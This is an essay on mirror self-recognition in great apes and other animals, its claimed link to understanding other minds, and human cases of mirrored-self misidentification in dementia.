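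The step from careful climbing to a concept of oneself is the weakest part of the argument. An orangutan could learn from experience which branches hold and which give way, just as a dog could learn which holes to avoid. When it stops and changes its mind, it may be thinking about the branches rather than itself. Cant's observations show that orangutans move less automatically than monkeys, but such observations cannot show what the orangutans are representing.

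### How well do the predictions hold up?

Orangutans still live in the way the hypothesis describes, so they should recognise themselves, and Gallup and Anderson consider it well established that they do. Chimpanzees and bonobos should have inherited the ability even though they spend more time on the ground. Chimpanzees have passed mirror tests in many laboratories, and several bonobos in two captive groups have used mirrors to explore their own bodies. Gibbons live in trees, but they are light and mostly swing from branch to branch, so they should fail, as should monkeys. Anderson and Gallup conclude that self-recognition among primates may be restricted to humans and great apes.

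Povinelli and Cant already knew most of this when they devised the hypothesis, so its fit with the mirror-test results is weak evidence for it. A primate that climbs like an orangutan but belongs to another group would be a better test. Frans de Waal told Wright that several species of spider monkey climb in ways as complex and premeditated as anything orangutans do. If so, complex climbing has not been enough to give monkeys self-recognition. Povinelli could reasonably reply that spider monkeys are too light for a fall to matter much, but then the hypothesis depends on body weight at least as much as on clambering, and very few living primates are heavy enough to test it.

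Gorillas don't help test the climbing hypothesis either, because it fits whether or not they recognise themselves. They descend from the same heavy, tree-living ancestor as the other great apes but now spend most of their time on the ground. If they recognise themselves, they could have inherited the ability, and if they don't, they could have lost it when they no longer needed it for climbing.

The trained macaques are more of a problem for Povinelli's argument that a monkey can do everything it needs to do without a sense of self. On that view, the macaques should have had no sense of self for training to build on, but training led several of them to explore their own bodies in mirrors.

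Some animals that don't climb have also shown signs of recognising themselves in mirrors. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* lists dolphins, elephants, corvids, horses and cleaner wrasse among the animals whose behaviour is consistent with passing the mark test. Some of these results are weakly supported, but if even one is sound, self-recognition doesn't require ancestors that risked falling from trees.

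This undermines Povinelli's best argument for the hypothesis about apes, which was that nobody else had explained why only great apes and humans pass. If a reef fish can pass too, a more general explanation may cover the apes as well. The hypothesis could still be right, because the same ability can evolve more than once for different reasons.

### A box with a lid

The hypothesis also implies that apes with a better understanding of their own weight should be more likely to recognise themselves. Children who are better at the shopping-cart task tend to pass the mark test. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same link in 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a Dutch zoo.

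They first gave each group small hand-held mirrors for two weeks, and similar pieces of clear plastic for a week before and a week after. They recorded 27 instances of an ape touching or grooming itself while looking into the mirror. A chimpanzee called Erika accounted for 22, a second chimpanzee for four, and a gorilla for one. Erika had a small abscess on her nose and used the mirror to watch herself trying to drain it.

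The team then gave the apes a wooden box that dispensed food under a hinged lid. When the box was on top of a pole, an ape had to climb onto it to reach the lid, and then get off the lid to open it. Chimpanzees succeeded in about 98% of attempts and gorillas in about 97%. When the box hung from ropes, the apes could sit either on it or on the less comfortable ropes beside it. They spent less time on this box than on a similar one with holes, from which they could get food without moving. They seem to have avoided sitting where their own bodies would block the lid.

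Opening the box efficiently did not correlate with using the mirror on oneself. But only two chimpanzees had clearly used the mirror on themselves, and nearly every ape did very well with the box, so a correlation would have been almost impossible to detect. The team acknowledges this and suggests using a harder box.

The gorillas' success with the box is more informative. Povinelli proposes that an ape recognises itself in a mirror because it already understands its own body as a cause. These gorillas behaved as if they understood that their weight was holding the lid down, but this did not help them with the mirror. But the apes might have opened the box without that understanding, because they could feel the lid move under them, had practised on easier versions, and could watch one another. Vanhooland and colleagues distinguish a body image, which is conscious knowledge of one's own body,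 from a body schema, which guides movement without needing awareness. If a body schema is enough to open the box, the gorillas may still lack whatever the mirror test requires.

### The gorilla record

Summaries of the gorilla evidence differ. *Intuitive optics* lists gorillas among the species that have spontaneously passed the mark test, while Vanhooland and colleagues find evidence of self-recognition in only three individuals. In *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022) reviewed 21 reports and classed 15 of them as mark tests.

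The earliest reports are anecdotes. In 1927 Robert Yerkes described a five-year-old gorilla, Congo, looking and feeling behind a mirror. A home-reared gorilla called Toto examined her teeth in a mirror but also attacked it. Snowflake, an albino, fled from his reflection and then beat on it with his teeth bared. Another young gorilla, Muni, used the mirror to examine parts of his body he could not normally see.

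Lethmate reported in 1974 that two of the four gorillas in the first mark test recognised themselves. The best-known failure came in 1981, when Suarez and Gallup gave four adults 80 hours with a mirror and then marked their faces and wrists under anaesthetic. The gorillas took an interest in the marks on their wrists but never touched those on their faces. In 1982, Ledbetter and Basen gave two more gorillas 400 hours of mirror exposure, and neither touched its mark.

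Francine Patterson reported that Koko, a gorilla famous for learning signs from American Sign Language, put on make-up in front of a mirror, photographed her own reflection and passed a mark test. Patterson did not use an anaesthetic and, according to Murray and colleagues, refused to let Gallup examine her videotapes.

Most of the other positive cases have some weakness:

- Parker saw two zoo gorillas wipe marks off while looking in a mirror, one of them with a tool. The other had marked herself by accident.
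- King, aged 22, touched a mark that his keeper had applied and smelled his fingers, but nobody had first counted how often he touched that spot without a mirror. Gallup saw the video and was not convinced.
- Muke, aged 26, touched her mark after being trained to find things that she could see only in a mirror.
- Xebo, aged 17, first touched his mark away from the mirror, then touched it again in front of the mirror. He smelled his fingers both times. He may have remembered seeing the mark, or he may have felt it.
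- Otto, aged 45, discovered the paint when some of it rubbed off on a water bottle. He touched his marks at the mirror when there was real paint on him but not after sham marking.

The gorilla Mopie has produced both negative and positive results in mirror tests. Shillito, Gallup and Beck tested him with another gorilla, Mandara, in the 1990s. Both touched their marked brows at times, but not notably more often with the mirror than without it. Shumaker and Swartz later trained Mopie to remove stickers from his enclosure and his own body, and to touch a laser dot. He then used the mirror to guide his hand to marks on himself. They argued that the training motivated him to show an ability he already had. Murray and colleagues reply that a trained pass is different from a spontaneous one. Their review also reports no untrained self-exploration by Mopie like that seen in the macaques.

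Two other gorillas, Etoumbi and Zoe, showed some self-directed behaviour but ignored their marks.

### Does the review settle it?

Murray and colleagues gave each study up to 15 points for its methods, such as hiding the marks from direct view and filming the test. They added five points if the gorillas used the mirror to explore themselves and ten if the gorillas touched the marks. Methods improved over the years, but studies with better methods were not significantly more likely to report self-recognition. The researchers suggest that gorillas, as a species, do not show compelling evidence of self-recognition, although they allow that individuals may vary widely.

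The combined scores are a poor guide to quality because half the points depend on the result. The study of Otto scored 80% and Suarez and Gallup's only 33%, although Suarez and Gallup's had the better methods score. The methods scores are also a problem because Murray and colleagues built their criteria around Suarez and Gallup's study, which shared the top methods score with an experiment by Shillito, Gallup and Beck. Gallup may well have run the best tests, but these scores can't establish that because the scale was modelled on his own work.

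The count also depends on what qualifies as a study. Touching of marks was reported in eight of the 15 mark tests, but four of those 15 are experiments on Mopie and Mandara, one of them without a mirror. Counting those four as one study makes the total eight out of 12.

The evidence for gorillas looks weaker when the studies are separated by how many animals they tested. All five studies of a single gorilla were positive, but only three of the seven that tested more than one were. Researchers with only one gorilla may be less likely to publish if it ignores its mark than if it touches it. Nobody knows how many failed tests of single gorillas went unreported.

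### Why do so few gorillas pass?

Avoiding eye contact may stop some gorillas from looking at their reflections for long enough to learn whose they are, but this common explanation doesn't seem to account for why most gorillas fail. Shillito's team used angled mirrors that let two gorillas see themselves without meeting their own gaze, but the gorillas did no better. The Dutch gorillas held mirrors up to their eyes for about as long as the chimpanzees did. Cameras could not show exactly where they were looking, but they were probably looking into the mirrors. The gorillas also handled the mirrors and plastic pieces for about 12 hours in total, compared with less than an hour and a half for the chimpanzees.

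Being raised by people might help gorillas pass the mirror test. Murray and colleagues note that three gorillas reported to have passed, in Patterson's work and in the case of King, had grown up with extensive human contact. Povinelli suggested that such an upbringing could reactivate a dormant capacity. It could also make a gorilla more used to mirrors or more inclined to do what people seem to want, and it may make eye contact easier. Hopkins, Mulholland and colleagues (2020), in *The role of early social rearing, neurological, and genetic factors*, found that chimpanzees raised by humans held mutual gaze for longer at a time than those raised by their mothers or born in the wild. If gorillas are similar, a human upbringing might help them with mirrors without changing their self-awareness.

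To test the idea, researchers would have to compare human-reared and mother-reared gorillas under the same conditions. The published successes are not enough, because they don't show how many human-reared gorillas would fail.

Some gorillas may fail because of the test itself. Experimenters often separate a gorilla from its group, which may upset it, and a gorilla might have little interest in marks. But gorillas do investigate marks on their wrists, and the Dutch gorillas stayed with their groups and had mirrors available all day. Better procedures have not made success noticeably more common, which makes it harder to blame procedure in general, though a gorilla like Mopie might still need an unusual incentive.

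The remaining explanation is that gorillas have mostly lost the ability. Povinelli thought that a change in the timing of their development had switched it off as they became more terrestrial. Gallup suggested that the benefits of self-awareness stopped outweighing its drawbacks once gorillas faced less competition for food and mates. He added that chimpanzees might now be losing it too. A partial loss would fit the finding that most gorillas fail and a few pass, but there is no direct evidence that it happened. It also isn't clear what they would have lost. The results with the boxes suggest that gorillas still take account of their own weight. *Video-mediated behavior in gorillas (G. g. gorilla)* (Murray, 2020) revisits work with live video in which a juvenile male used the picture of himself to look inside his mouth. Murray treats self-recognition as something a gorilla may have to some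 degree.

The best explanation for the mixed results in gorillas is that self-recognition is either uncommon in the species or rarely shown, and that some of the reported successes are false positives. Current evidence can't distinguish an uncommon ability from one that gorillas seldom use.

### Chimpanzees differ too

Many chimpanzees fail tests of mirror self-recognition, despite the species' reputation for passing them. Vanhooland and colleagues report that only 30 of 92 chimpanzees in a survey published by Povinelli and colleagues in 1993 showed any self-directed behaviour at a mirror. Swartz and Evans found that only one of 11 chimpanzees passed the mark test.

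About 80% of chimpanzees aged 8 to 16 show signs of self-recognition, but only about 35% of older ones do. Adults spend as much time looking at mirrors as younger chimpanzees, so boredom with mirrors doesn't obviously explain the drop. The older ones may recognise themselves but have lost interest in inspecting parts of their bodies, such as their teeth.

The Dutch chimpanzees were 35 years old on average, and only two of 15 clearly used the mirror to examine themselves, which is low even for their age. Some of the older ones had also lived with full-length mirrors about 20 years earlier. The gorillas averaged 15 years, an age at which most chimpanzees do well. If gorillas develop on a similar schedule, their results are worse than they seem without accounting for age.

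Upbringing affects chimpanzees as well. Those reared in isolation fail to recognise themselves, according to Murray and colleagues.

Some of the variation may be biological. Researchers scanned the brains of 60 chimpanzees and compared a bundle of nerve fibres that links frontal and parietal regions involved in producing and perceiving actions. In the chimpanzees that recognised themselves, parts of this bundle were more strongly developed on the right side relative to the left. People also rely on a mainly right-sided network to recognise themselves. But this is only a correlation, and experience can shape a chimpanzee's brain. Other work has linked behaviour at the mirror to variants of a receptor gene for vasopressin, a hormone that influences social behaviour. These variants might affect how strongly a chimpanzee reacts to what looks like a stranger in the mirror, and so how soon it calms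 down enough to learn that the reflection is its own.

None of this shows how heritable mirror self-recognition is. Chimpanzees' overall performance on a set of 13 cognitive tasks is partly heritable, but a chimpanzee could do well on those tasks and still ignore its reflection.

### What can it mean for a species to pass or fail?

A convincing pass by a single gorilla would show that a gorilla can recognise itself, but not that most gorillas can or that the next one tested will. Failures are weaker evidence about a species than people tend to assume, especially in small samples.

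If a third of gorillas would pass, as in Povinelli's chimpanzee survey, the chance that four gorillas chosen at random would all fail is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. Suarez and Gallup's four failures are therefore quite compatible with gorillas passing as often as an average group of chimpanzees. The chance that 11 gorillas would all fail is only about 1%, so the Dutch result is stronger evidence of a difference. But if gorillas pass only as often as the chimpanzees at the same zoo, two in 15, the chance of 11 failures is also about 20%.

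Human results vary widely too. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, a study of finches and crows, cites an experiment in rural Kenya in which only two of 82 children passed or showed any response to the mark, and suggests that culture or a lack of early experience with mirrors might be responsible. Low pass rates alone therefore don't justify concluding that gorillas have lost the capacity for self-recognition, any more than they justify concluding that about these children.

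The variation also makes it harder to compare results across tests. If one group of gorillas opens boxes and another group fails with mirrors, the groups might differ in age or upbringing, so the results wouldn't show that any single gorilla has one ability without the other. Researchers can find a dissociation within individuals only by giving the same animals both tests. Vanhooland's team did this, and most of their apes succeeded with the box but showed no sign of self-recognition in the mirror. This was true of both the gorillas and the chimpanzees, a species that supposedly passes the mirror test.

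## Does recognising oneself in a mirror go with understanding other minds?

Success with the box did not predict how the Dutch apes would behave at a mirror. Gallup expected a much closer link between mirror self-recognition and understanding other minds, arguing in 1982 that an animal that can recognise itself can also attribute mental states to others.

### From the mirror to other minds

His argument, which he developed in later papers, has three premises:

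1. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror has a concept of itself.
2. An animal with a concept of itself is aware of its own mental states.
3. An animal that is aware of its own mental states can use them to model the mental states of others.

Suppose Tom burns his tongue on some soup and then sees Maria about to taste hers. He knows how the soup felt and that it made him drop his spoon, so he can guess what Maria will feel and do. Gallup and colleagues called this kind of self-knowledge an "inductive springboard".

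The premises are only about animals that pass the mirror test. Gallup also expected species that fail it to lack any understanding of other minds, which requires a fourth premise, that there is no other way to gain that understanding. This premise seems too strong, since a man born colour-blind can learn that other people see a difference between red and green that he has never seen.

An animal that recognised itself but did not understand other minds would count against the first three premises, and an animal with the reverse pattern would count against the fourth. The first case would not be quite decisive, because Gallup and colleagues wrote only that a self-aware animal is "in a position to" model other minds, so it might not do so. Nor would the second, because Kohda and colleagues propose that self-awareness may be a prerequisite for understanding other minds. If so, any species that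 understands other minds is self-aware, and any failure on the mirror test by such a species is a false negative.

### The weakest premise

Premise 2 is the weakest because, much as Morin argued, an animal might recognise its own body without thinking about its mind. *Mirror self-recognition and self-identification* (Boyle, 2018) discusses two accounts of how this could work. Robert Mitchell's relies on kinaesthetic-visual matching, which he thinks gives an animal a rough picture of its own outline. On the other account, the animal matches a mental model of its body as it is with a second model of its body as the mirror shows it.

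When experimenters secretly changed infants' clothes before marking them, the infants did worse at recognising themselves in a mirror. They did much better after they had a chance to see what they were wearing. This suggests that they were comparing the reflection with what they knew about how they looked, which doesn't require knowing anything about beliefs or feelings. Boyle points out that an animal has to use its senses to make this comparison but doesn't have to think about those senses.

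Boyle nevertheless thinks these accounts are incomplete. Monkeys can see much of their own bodies and can use mirrors to find food. If self-recognition required only knowledge of one's appearance and some understanding of mirrors, monkeys should be capable of it. According to Boyle, they fail because they cannot think "that's me".

In her example, Winnie-the-Pooh follows tracks around a thicket, believing that a "woozle" left them, until Christopher Robin tells him that he has been walking in circles. Pooh knew all along that he was walking, but he had to learn that he was the creature leaving the tracks.

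Most thoughts about oneself don't involve this step. A hungry animal does not have to work out who is hungry. Philosophers call such thoughts immune to error through misidentification, because someone who feels hunger cannot be mistaken about whose hunger it is. But a man who sees an angry face on a live video and takes it for his own may have picked out the wrong person. Boyle calls the capacity for the first kind of thought subjective self-awareness, and considers it widespread among animals. Her term for the second capacity is objective self-awareness, which means thinking of oneself as one object among others. In her view, an animal needs it to recognise itself in a mirror.

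This is a more modest version of premise 1, but it doesn't support premise 2, because an animal can think "that's me" without thinking about any of its mental states. Boyle suggests that objective self-awareness could still be a step towards understanding other minds. An animal that can think of itself from the outside might eventually distinguish how things seem to it from how they are, and it would need that distinction to understand that others can be wrong.

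Nobody has an independent test for the "that's me" thoughts in Boyle's account, and the main evidence that monkeys lack them is the failure that this lack is supposed to explain. The trained macaques also suggest a simpler explanation, because they found marks on their own faces after learning to match the felt position of an arm with a place in the mirror. Boyle asks why felt movement should matter so much when monkeys can already see their own bodies. One answer is that matching the movements it feels with those it sees helps a monkey tell its reflection from another monkey, while knowing what its arms look like does not. Boyle allows that training might develop objective self-awareness, so the macaque result doesn't refute her account, but Mitchell's account explains it at least as well.

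### Judging what others can see

Macaques are also a good test of Gallup's fourth premise, since they fail mirror tests unless people train them. Flombaum and Santos let free-ranging rhesus macaques choose which of two people to steal a grape from. The monkeys preferred to steal from the person who could not see the grape, for instance because he had turned his back or a barrier blocked his view. Krupenye and Call (2020) reviewed such work on apes, monkeys and corvids (the crow family), and suggest that some species share core parts of the human ability to understand others.

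The main rival explanation is that the monkeys were responding to visible cues. A monkey that has learned to steal when it can't see a person's eyes would succeed without understanding what seeing is. Similar objections apply to studies of apes. In one experiment, apes watched a video in which someone removed a hidden object while an actor was away. When the actor returned, the apes looked towards the place where he would wrongly expect to find it. Krachun and Lurz told Scientific American, in *Chimps May Be Capable of Comprehending the Minds of Others*, that the apes could have relied on a rule that "agents search for things where they last saw them".

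Cecilia Heyes, who criticised Gallup's statistics, had proposed an experiment to rule out explanations based on such rules. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that differ visibly only in colour, and finds that it can see through only one pair. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. Nothing about the wearer's eyes or posture shows whether he can see, so the animal has to rely on its own experience. This is also the best test so far of Gallup's premise 3, about using one's own experience to understand others.

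Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) adapted this for chimpanzees in *The goggles experiment*, with mixed results. When the chimpanzees competed with a person for food, they preferred to steal from a box whose lid they knew was opaque from the person's side, although both lids looked the same to them at the time. But in a version with face masks, they followed a person's gaze about equally whether or not he could see through his mask.

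*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined the goggles test with the video. The researchers showed 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans) a new cloth barrier and held food and other objects behind it. For 23 apes the barrier was opaque. For the other 24 it looked opaque from a distance but was see-through at close range.

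All the apes then watched the same video. An actor saw an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes, and then went behind the barrier. While he was there, the character moved the object to the second box and then took it away. The actor came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque should have expected him to search the first box, whereas apes that knew it as see-through should have had no such expectation, because he would have seen the character take the object away.

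The team scored each ape by subtracting the time it looked at the second box from the time it looked at the first, then dividing by the sum of the two times. An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the second for one would score (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Seventeen apes looked at neither box, so 30 had scores. The opaque group favoured the first box (p = 0.019), and the see-through group had no significant preference (p = 0.42). The two groups' scores differed (p = 0.033).

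This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The apes' first looks showed no clear effect. Seven of 13 in the opaque group looked at the first box first, compared with six of 17 in the see-through group (p = 0.46). The team started with a black barrier, but it frightened one chimpanzee and was harder to see through, so they switched to a white one and analysed only those results. That was probably sensible, but they made that decision during the study. Researchers have had trouble reproducing this version of the looking test in humans, although the same team had previously found a similar result in apes.

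Even if the effect is real, the apes may not have drawn on any knowledge of their own minds. Someone who finds that a frosted door hides the towels behind it can work out that it hides them from other people too, without recalling what it was like not to see them. The apes could likewise have learned that the barrier blocks a line of sight. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that the apes must at least have learned how the barrier affects seeing and applied what they learned from their own case to someone else. They also acknowledge that the apes might track only where the actor last encountered the object, which is simpler than understanding that he has a false belief.

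The best evidence against Gallup's fourth premise comes from ravens. Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, found no evidence that ravens, carrion crows or azure-winged magpies recognise themselves. But Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner found that ravens that hear raven sounds from the next room protect their hidden food as if another raven were watching, though only if a peephole between the rooms is open. The ravens had looked through the peephole before the test. During it they could not see another raven, so they could not have been reacting to its gaze.

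A raven might still have learned to associate an open peephole with competition for food. It seems more likely to me that it had learned what the hole was for, but in either case it would not need to think about minds if a rule about lines of sight is enough to explain its behaviour.

Dogs, which also fail the mark test, behaved as Gallup would have predicted. They respond to whether a person's eyes are open and whether something blocks the person's view. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tested whether dogs can judge what a person sees without such cues. They tested 92 pet dogs in total across two versions of the goggles test, using one blue and one yellow tunnel. One tunnel had a transparent screen inside and the other an opaque one, but the dogs could not see the screens from where they started.

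In the first version, the experimenter hid behind the tunnels and made chopping sounds so that the dogs would want to look at her. Of the 32 dogs analysed, 23 went first to the tunnel they could see through, so most evidently remembered which it was. The experimenter then looked down one tunnel towards a bucket at the far end. The dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze when she could see the bucket than when the opaque screen blocked her view. In the second version, the dogs did not prefer to steal a forbidden treat from the place she could not see.

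These dogs could use what they knew about the screens to get a better view for themselves, but apparently not to work out what someone else could see. Their failure in the gaze-following test is not very informative on its own, since chimpanzees also failed that kind of test. Chimpanzees did succeed in the stealing test, so the dogs' failure there is more of a contrast. But the dogs may have failed for other reasons, such as trusting a person's gaze even when it makes no sense, or finding it hard to take a remembered screen into account when tempted.

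The evidence across species is mixed. Findings in ravens and macaques suggest that an animal can take account of what others see without recognising itself in a mirror, but those in dogs are compatible with Gallup's proposed link between self-recognition and understanding other minds. The perspective taking reported in cleaner wrasse is too basic to settle the question.

### Do individuals that pass do better?

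Species differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of self-recognition. Comparing individuals within a species avoids some of this problem. Krachun, Lurz and colleagues (2019) gave chimpanzees a mark test and a range of social tests. The chimpanzees that showed self-recognition tended to do significantly better on the social tests. The researchers concluded that the two abilities have closely linked evolutionary origins.

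But the results were weakest for the tests most relevant here, two tests of perspective taking that the team called the back-turned and over-the-shoulder tests. Neither showed a significant difference between the groups, although scores on the back-turned test did correlate with performance at the mirror. The team suggested that its samples were too small. It estimated that the chance of detecting a difference like the one it observed was at most 50% for the back-turned test and 20% for the over-the-shoulder test. These estimates add little, because they were calculated from the same data as the negative results, and a negative result usually produces a low estimate. A larger sample might reveal a link or confirm that there isn't one.

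A chimpanzee could also do well on both kinds of test because it is young, attentive or comfortable around people. Pope, Russell and Hopkins (2015), in *The association between imitation recognition and socio-communicative competencies in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, offer some evidence against general intelligence as the explanation. They looked for signs that 49 chimpanzees noticed when someone imitated them, such as repeating an action or varying it to test the imitator. Those that consistently noticed did better on social tasks but not on physical ones. Noticing an imitator and recognising oneself are different abilities, but both involve matching one's own movements with those of a figure one can see. That matching might explain the link between mirror self-recognition and social skills without any awareness of one's own mind.

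Some cases from human development are harder for Gallup. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known false-belief test. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. Another doll, Anne, then moves the marble to her own box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

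In 1985, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave a false-belief task to 20 autistic children, and 16 failed. Of the children with Down's syndrome, 12 of 14 passed, as did 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers. The autistic children had a higher average mental age than the other two groups, so general delay does not explain the result. In 1984, Spiker and Ricks reported that 36 of 52 autistic children (69%) recognised themselves in a mirror.

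Together, these results suggest that many autistic children can recognise themselves but have difficulty with false beliefs. The two studies tested different children, so they do not prove this. The four of 20 autistic children who passed the false-belief test could have been the only ones in that group who would have recognised themselves, but that seems unlikely given how many did so in the other study.

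The rival explanation is that children fail the Sally-Anne task because they have trouble following the story, remembering where the marble was or understanding the question. Many autistic people pass such tests when they are older. Senju and colleagues found that adults with Asperger syndrome could answer questions about false beliefs but did not spontaneously look where a mistaken person would search. Since someone can pass one test of understanding beliefs and fail another, it would be wrong to conclude from a single test that autistic people lack a theory of mind.

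Typical children show a similar gap. Most recognise themselves by about the age of two but don't pass the Sally-Anne task until about four. Gallup could reply that self-awareness takes time to lead to an understanding of other minds, or that the task is needlessly hard. In support of the second reply, Senju and colleagues found that 18-month-olds used their own experience of a blindfold to anticipate what someone wearing it would do. But if a child can go for two years, or much longer, without using self-awareness to understand other people's beliefs, passing the mark test is a poor guide to what that child understands about them.

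### Does company come first?

Gallup thought that social life also helps to create a sense of self. In his view, an animal must learn from others that it is like them but distinct from them before it can use its own experience to understand them. He wrote in 1977 that early social experience appeared to influence self-recognition in chimpanzees. Two chimpanzees raised in isolation began to show signs of self-recognition after living together, while a third that stayed alone did not.

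Three chimpanzees is a very small sample, and isolation does more than deprive a young ape of information about itself. It can leave the animal fearful and disturbed, so company might help simply by making it calm enough to explore a mirror. An isolated chimpanzee also has little chance to learn what chimpanzees look like.

An experiment with mice makes this last explanation more plausible. Yokose, Marks and Kitamura put white ink on the foreheads of black mice that were used to mirrors. The mice groomed their heads more in front of the mirror if the patch was large, but not if it was small or if the ink was black. Mice that had grown up alone did not do this, and neither did black mice that had grown up with white ones. So the mice had to have grown up with others that looked like them.

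A black mouse that has lived with other black mice may know that a white patch on a black head is unusual. It does not need a concept of itself as an individual to know that. The mice also seemed to need to feel the ink, so de Waal's objection to the wrasse experiments applies here too. The mouse study shows that social experience can change how an animal responds to a marked reflection, but not that it does so by giving the animal a sense of self.

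Upbringing may affect human children too. Boyle notes that researchers have linked cultural differences in mirror self-recognition to how much carers emphasise a child's individuality and autonomy. She speculates that this emphasis helps children think of themselves as objects in the world. It might also just make them more willing to respond to a mark in front of an adult.

In *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, Lei (2023) looked for a connection between sociality and self-recognition across more than 30 species and found that only social animals consistently recognised themselves. The solitary species in the review (giant pandas, sun bears and octopuses) all failed. But by Lei's assessment, only five species other than humans, or about one in six, had convincing or strongly suggestive evidence of self-recognition. If solitary species were as likely to pass as any others, the chance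 that all three would fail is (5/6)³, or about 58%. Most of the social species have not convincingly passed either. Baboons, for example, live in large troops with complicated relationships, but they ignored the laser dots on their faces.

### Knowing that one can be seen

Most of these experiments don't measure social self-awareness, because they don't require the animal to treat itself as something others can see. The mark test doesn't measure it either, since an animal can remove a mark without caring how it looks to others.

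Hare, Call and Tomasello had eight chimpanzees compete with a person for food. From the first trials, the chimpanzees tended to approach by a route that hid them from view, sometimes taking a detour. In another experiment, Lurz, Krachun and colleagues found that chimpanzees made more visual gestures to a person who could see them, even when the person could see them only in a mirror.

The second result is particularly relevant because it connects mirrors with being seen. A chimpanzee that understands that someone else can see its reflection has some idea of itself as an object of that person's attention. But whenever a person can see a chimpanzee's face in a mirror, the chimpanzee can see the person's face there too, so it might gesture whenever it sees a face looking towards it. Similarly, a chimpanzee might take the hidden route because it feels safer when it can't see its rival.

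A better test would change how the animal looks without changing anyone's line of sight. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee that passes the mark test sees in a mirror that it has stolen fruit smeared on its face. If it wiped the fruit off when it expected a dominant chimpanzee to arrive, but left it there when it expected to be alone, it would be behaving much like a job applicant who checks her teeth before an interview.

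## What do people keep of their self-knowledge when they no longer recognise their reflection?

Some people stop recognising their own reflections after brain damage or in dementia, a condition psychologists call mirrored-self misidentification, or the mirror sign. Unlike chimpanzees, these people can usually tell researchers who they think is in the mirror and what else they know about themselves. If they still know their own feelings, abilities and character, that knowledge does not depend on recognising a reflection, at least in an adult.

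### Two men who saw a stranger

*Mirrored-self misidentification* (Breen, Caine and Coltheart, 2001) described two men in the early stages of dementia, FE and TH, for whom the mirror sign was one of the first symptoms. This makes their cases unusually informative, because in late dementia so many abilities have failed that it is hard to tell how the mirror sign relates to the other impairments. Both men did badly at tasks that rely on the right side of the brain, but their performance on tasks that rely on the left was relatively unaffected.

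Each man believed for months that a stranger had moved into his home. *Mirrors, Misidentification, and the Sense of the Self*, a philosophy paper, quotes a conversation that Nora Breen had with FE in front of a mirror. She pointed to her reflection and asked who it was. FE didn't know at first, but then he said it was her and, after some hesitation, remembered her name. When she pointed to his reflection, he said he did not know what to call the man. It made him "a bit sick" that the man "moves about freely with us", and he avoided being too friendly.

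FE had clearly kept some self-knowledge. He included himself in "us", reported how he felt, and could explain how he behaved towards the intruder. His case illustrates why Morin, in *Self-recognition, theory-of-mind, and self-awareness*, argues against equating mirror self-recognition with full self-awareness, since FE could still report a private feeling when he could no longer identify his public appearance. A few conversational remarks are limited evidence, though. The testing concentrated on faces and mirrors, so it shows much more about what the two men had lost than about what they had kept.

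FE had serious difficulty with faces, while TH was relatively good with them but had mirror agnosia, so he no longer understood reflections. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay report in *Delusional Belief* that TH treated a mirror as a window or a hole in the wall. When someone held an object over his shoulder so that he could see it only in the mirror, he repeatedly reached into or around the mirror to get it. Even macaques that fail the mark test are better at using a mirror to find things.

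If TH thought he was looking into another room, he should have had trouble with everyone's reflection, including Breen's. FE's problem was more specific to his own reflection. But both men might have failed a mark test in the same way, and that result alone would not have shown that FE had trouble with faces and TH with mirrors.

If FE was bad at faces, he could have recognised Breen's reflection by her clothes or her position, since she was right beside him. But he also had the information he needed to recognise himself, because he could see his own sleeves and feel himself move whenever the "stranger" moved, and he still did not correct his mistake.

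### Why didn't they reject the idea?

Coltheart and colleagues attribute such delusions to two separate impairments. The first produces an odd experience that suggests a strange idea, and the second stops the person from rejecting that idea. Hirstein credits Langdon and Coltheart with the first fully explicit version of this hypothesis, in 2000.

Much of the evidence comes from Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that someone close to them, often their husband or wife, has been replaced by an impostor. People normally sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face, which researchers can measure as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Ellis and colleagues found no such increase in five patients with Capgras delusion, although they could identify the famous faces in the experiment. A man who sees his wife's face without his usual response has something surprising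 to explain, and her being a stranger would explain it.

But people with damage to a lower, central part of the frontal lobes also lack this response, and they don't think their relatives are impostors, so the missing response isn't enough to cause the delusion. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that people with Capgras delusion must also have trouble evaluating beliefs. A man with the delusion can't dismiss the idea that an impostor has replaced his wife, even when the woman knows details of his past and everyone else says she is his wife.

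The same reasoning applies to the mirror. FE saw a face that didn't match his memory of his own face or of anyone else's he knew, as a stranger's face wouldn't. TH saw someone who seemed to be in another room, and he knew he wasn't in another room himself. Seeing a different person would explain both experiences. But many people who have trouble perceiving faces don't take their reflections for strangers, and neither do some people with mirror agnosia. So FE and TH probably had a second impairment.

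Coltheart and colleagues suggest that this impairment involves the right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, towards the side. The evidence from FE and TH only weakly supports that location. Their test results pointed to the right hemisphere but could not show which part of it was damaged, and their brain scans did not clearly show more damage on one side.

Coltheart and colleagues argue that FE's ability to evaluate beliefs was weakened rather than lost, which would explain why he had one odd belief about his mirror instead of many odd beliefs. On their account, he could reject a passing odd idea, but he saw the same misleading evidence every time he looked in the mirror. They support this with a treatment for another delusion, somatoparaphrenia, in which a patient denies owning a paralysed arm or leg. Cold water in the left ear, which stimulates the right side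 of the brain, can make the patient accept the limb for a few hours. However, the water may change how the limb feels rather than improve the patient's judgement.

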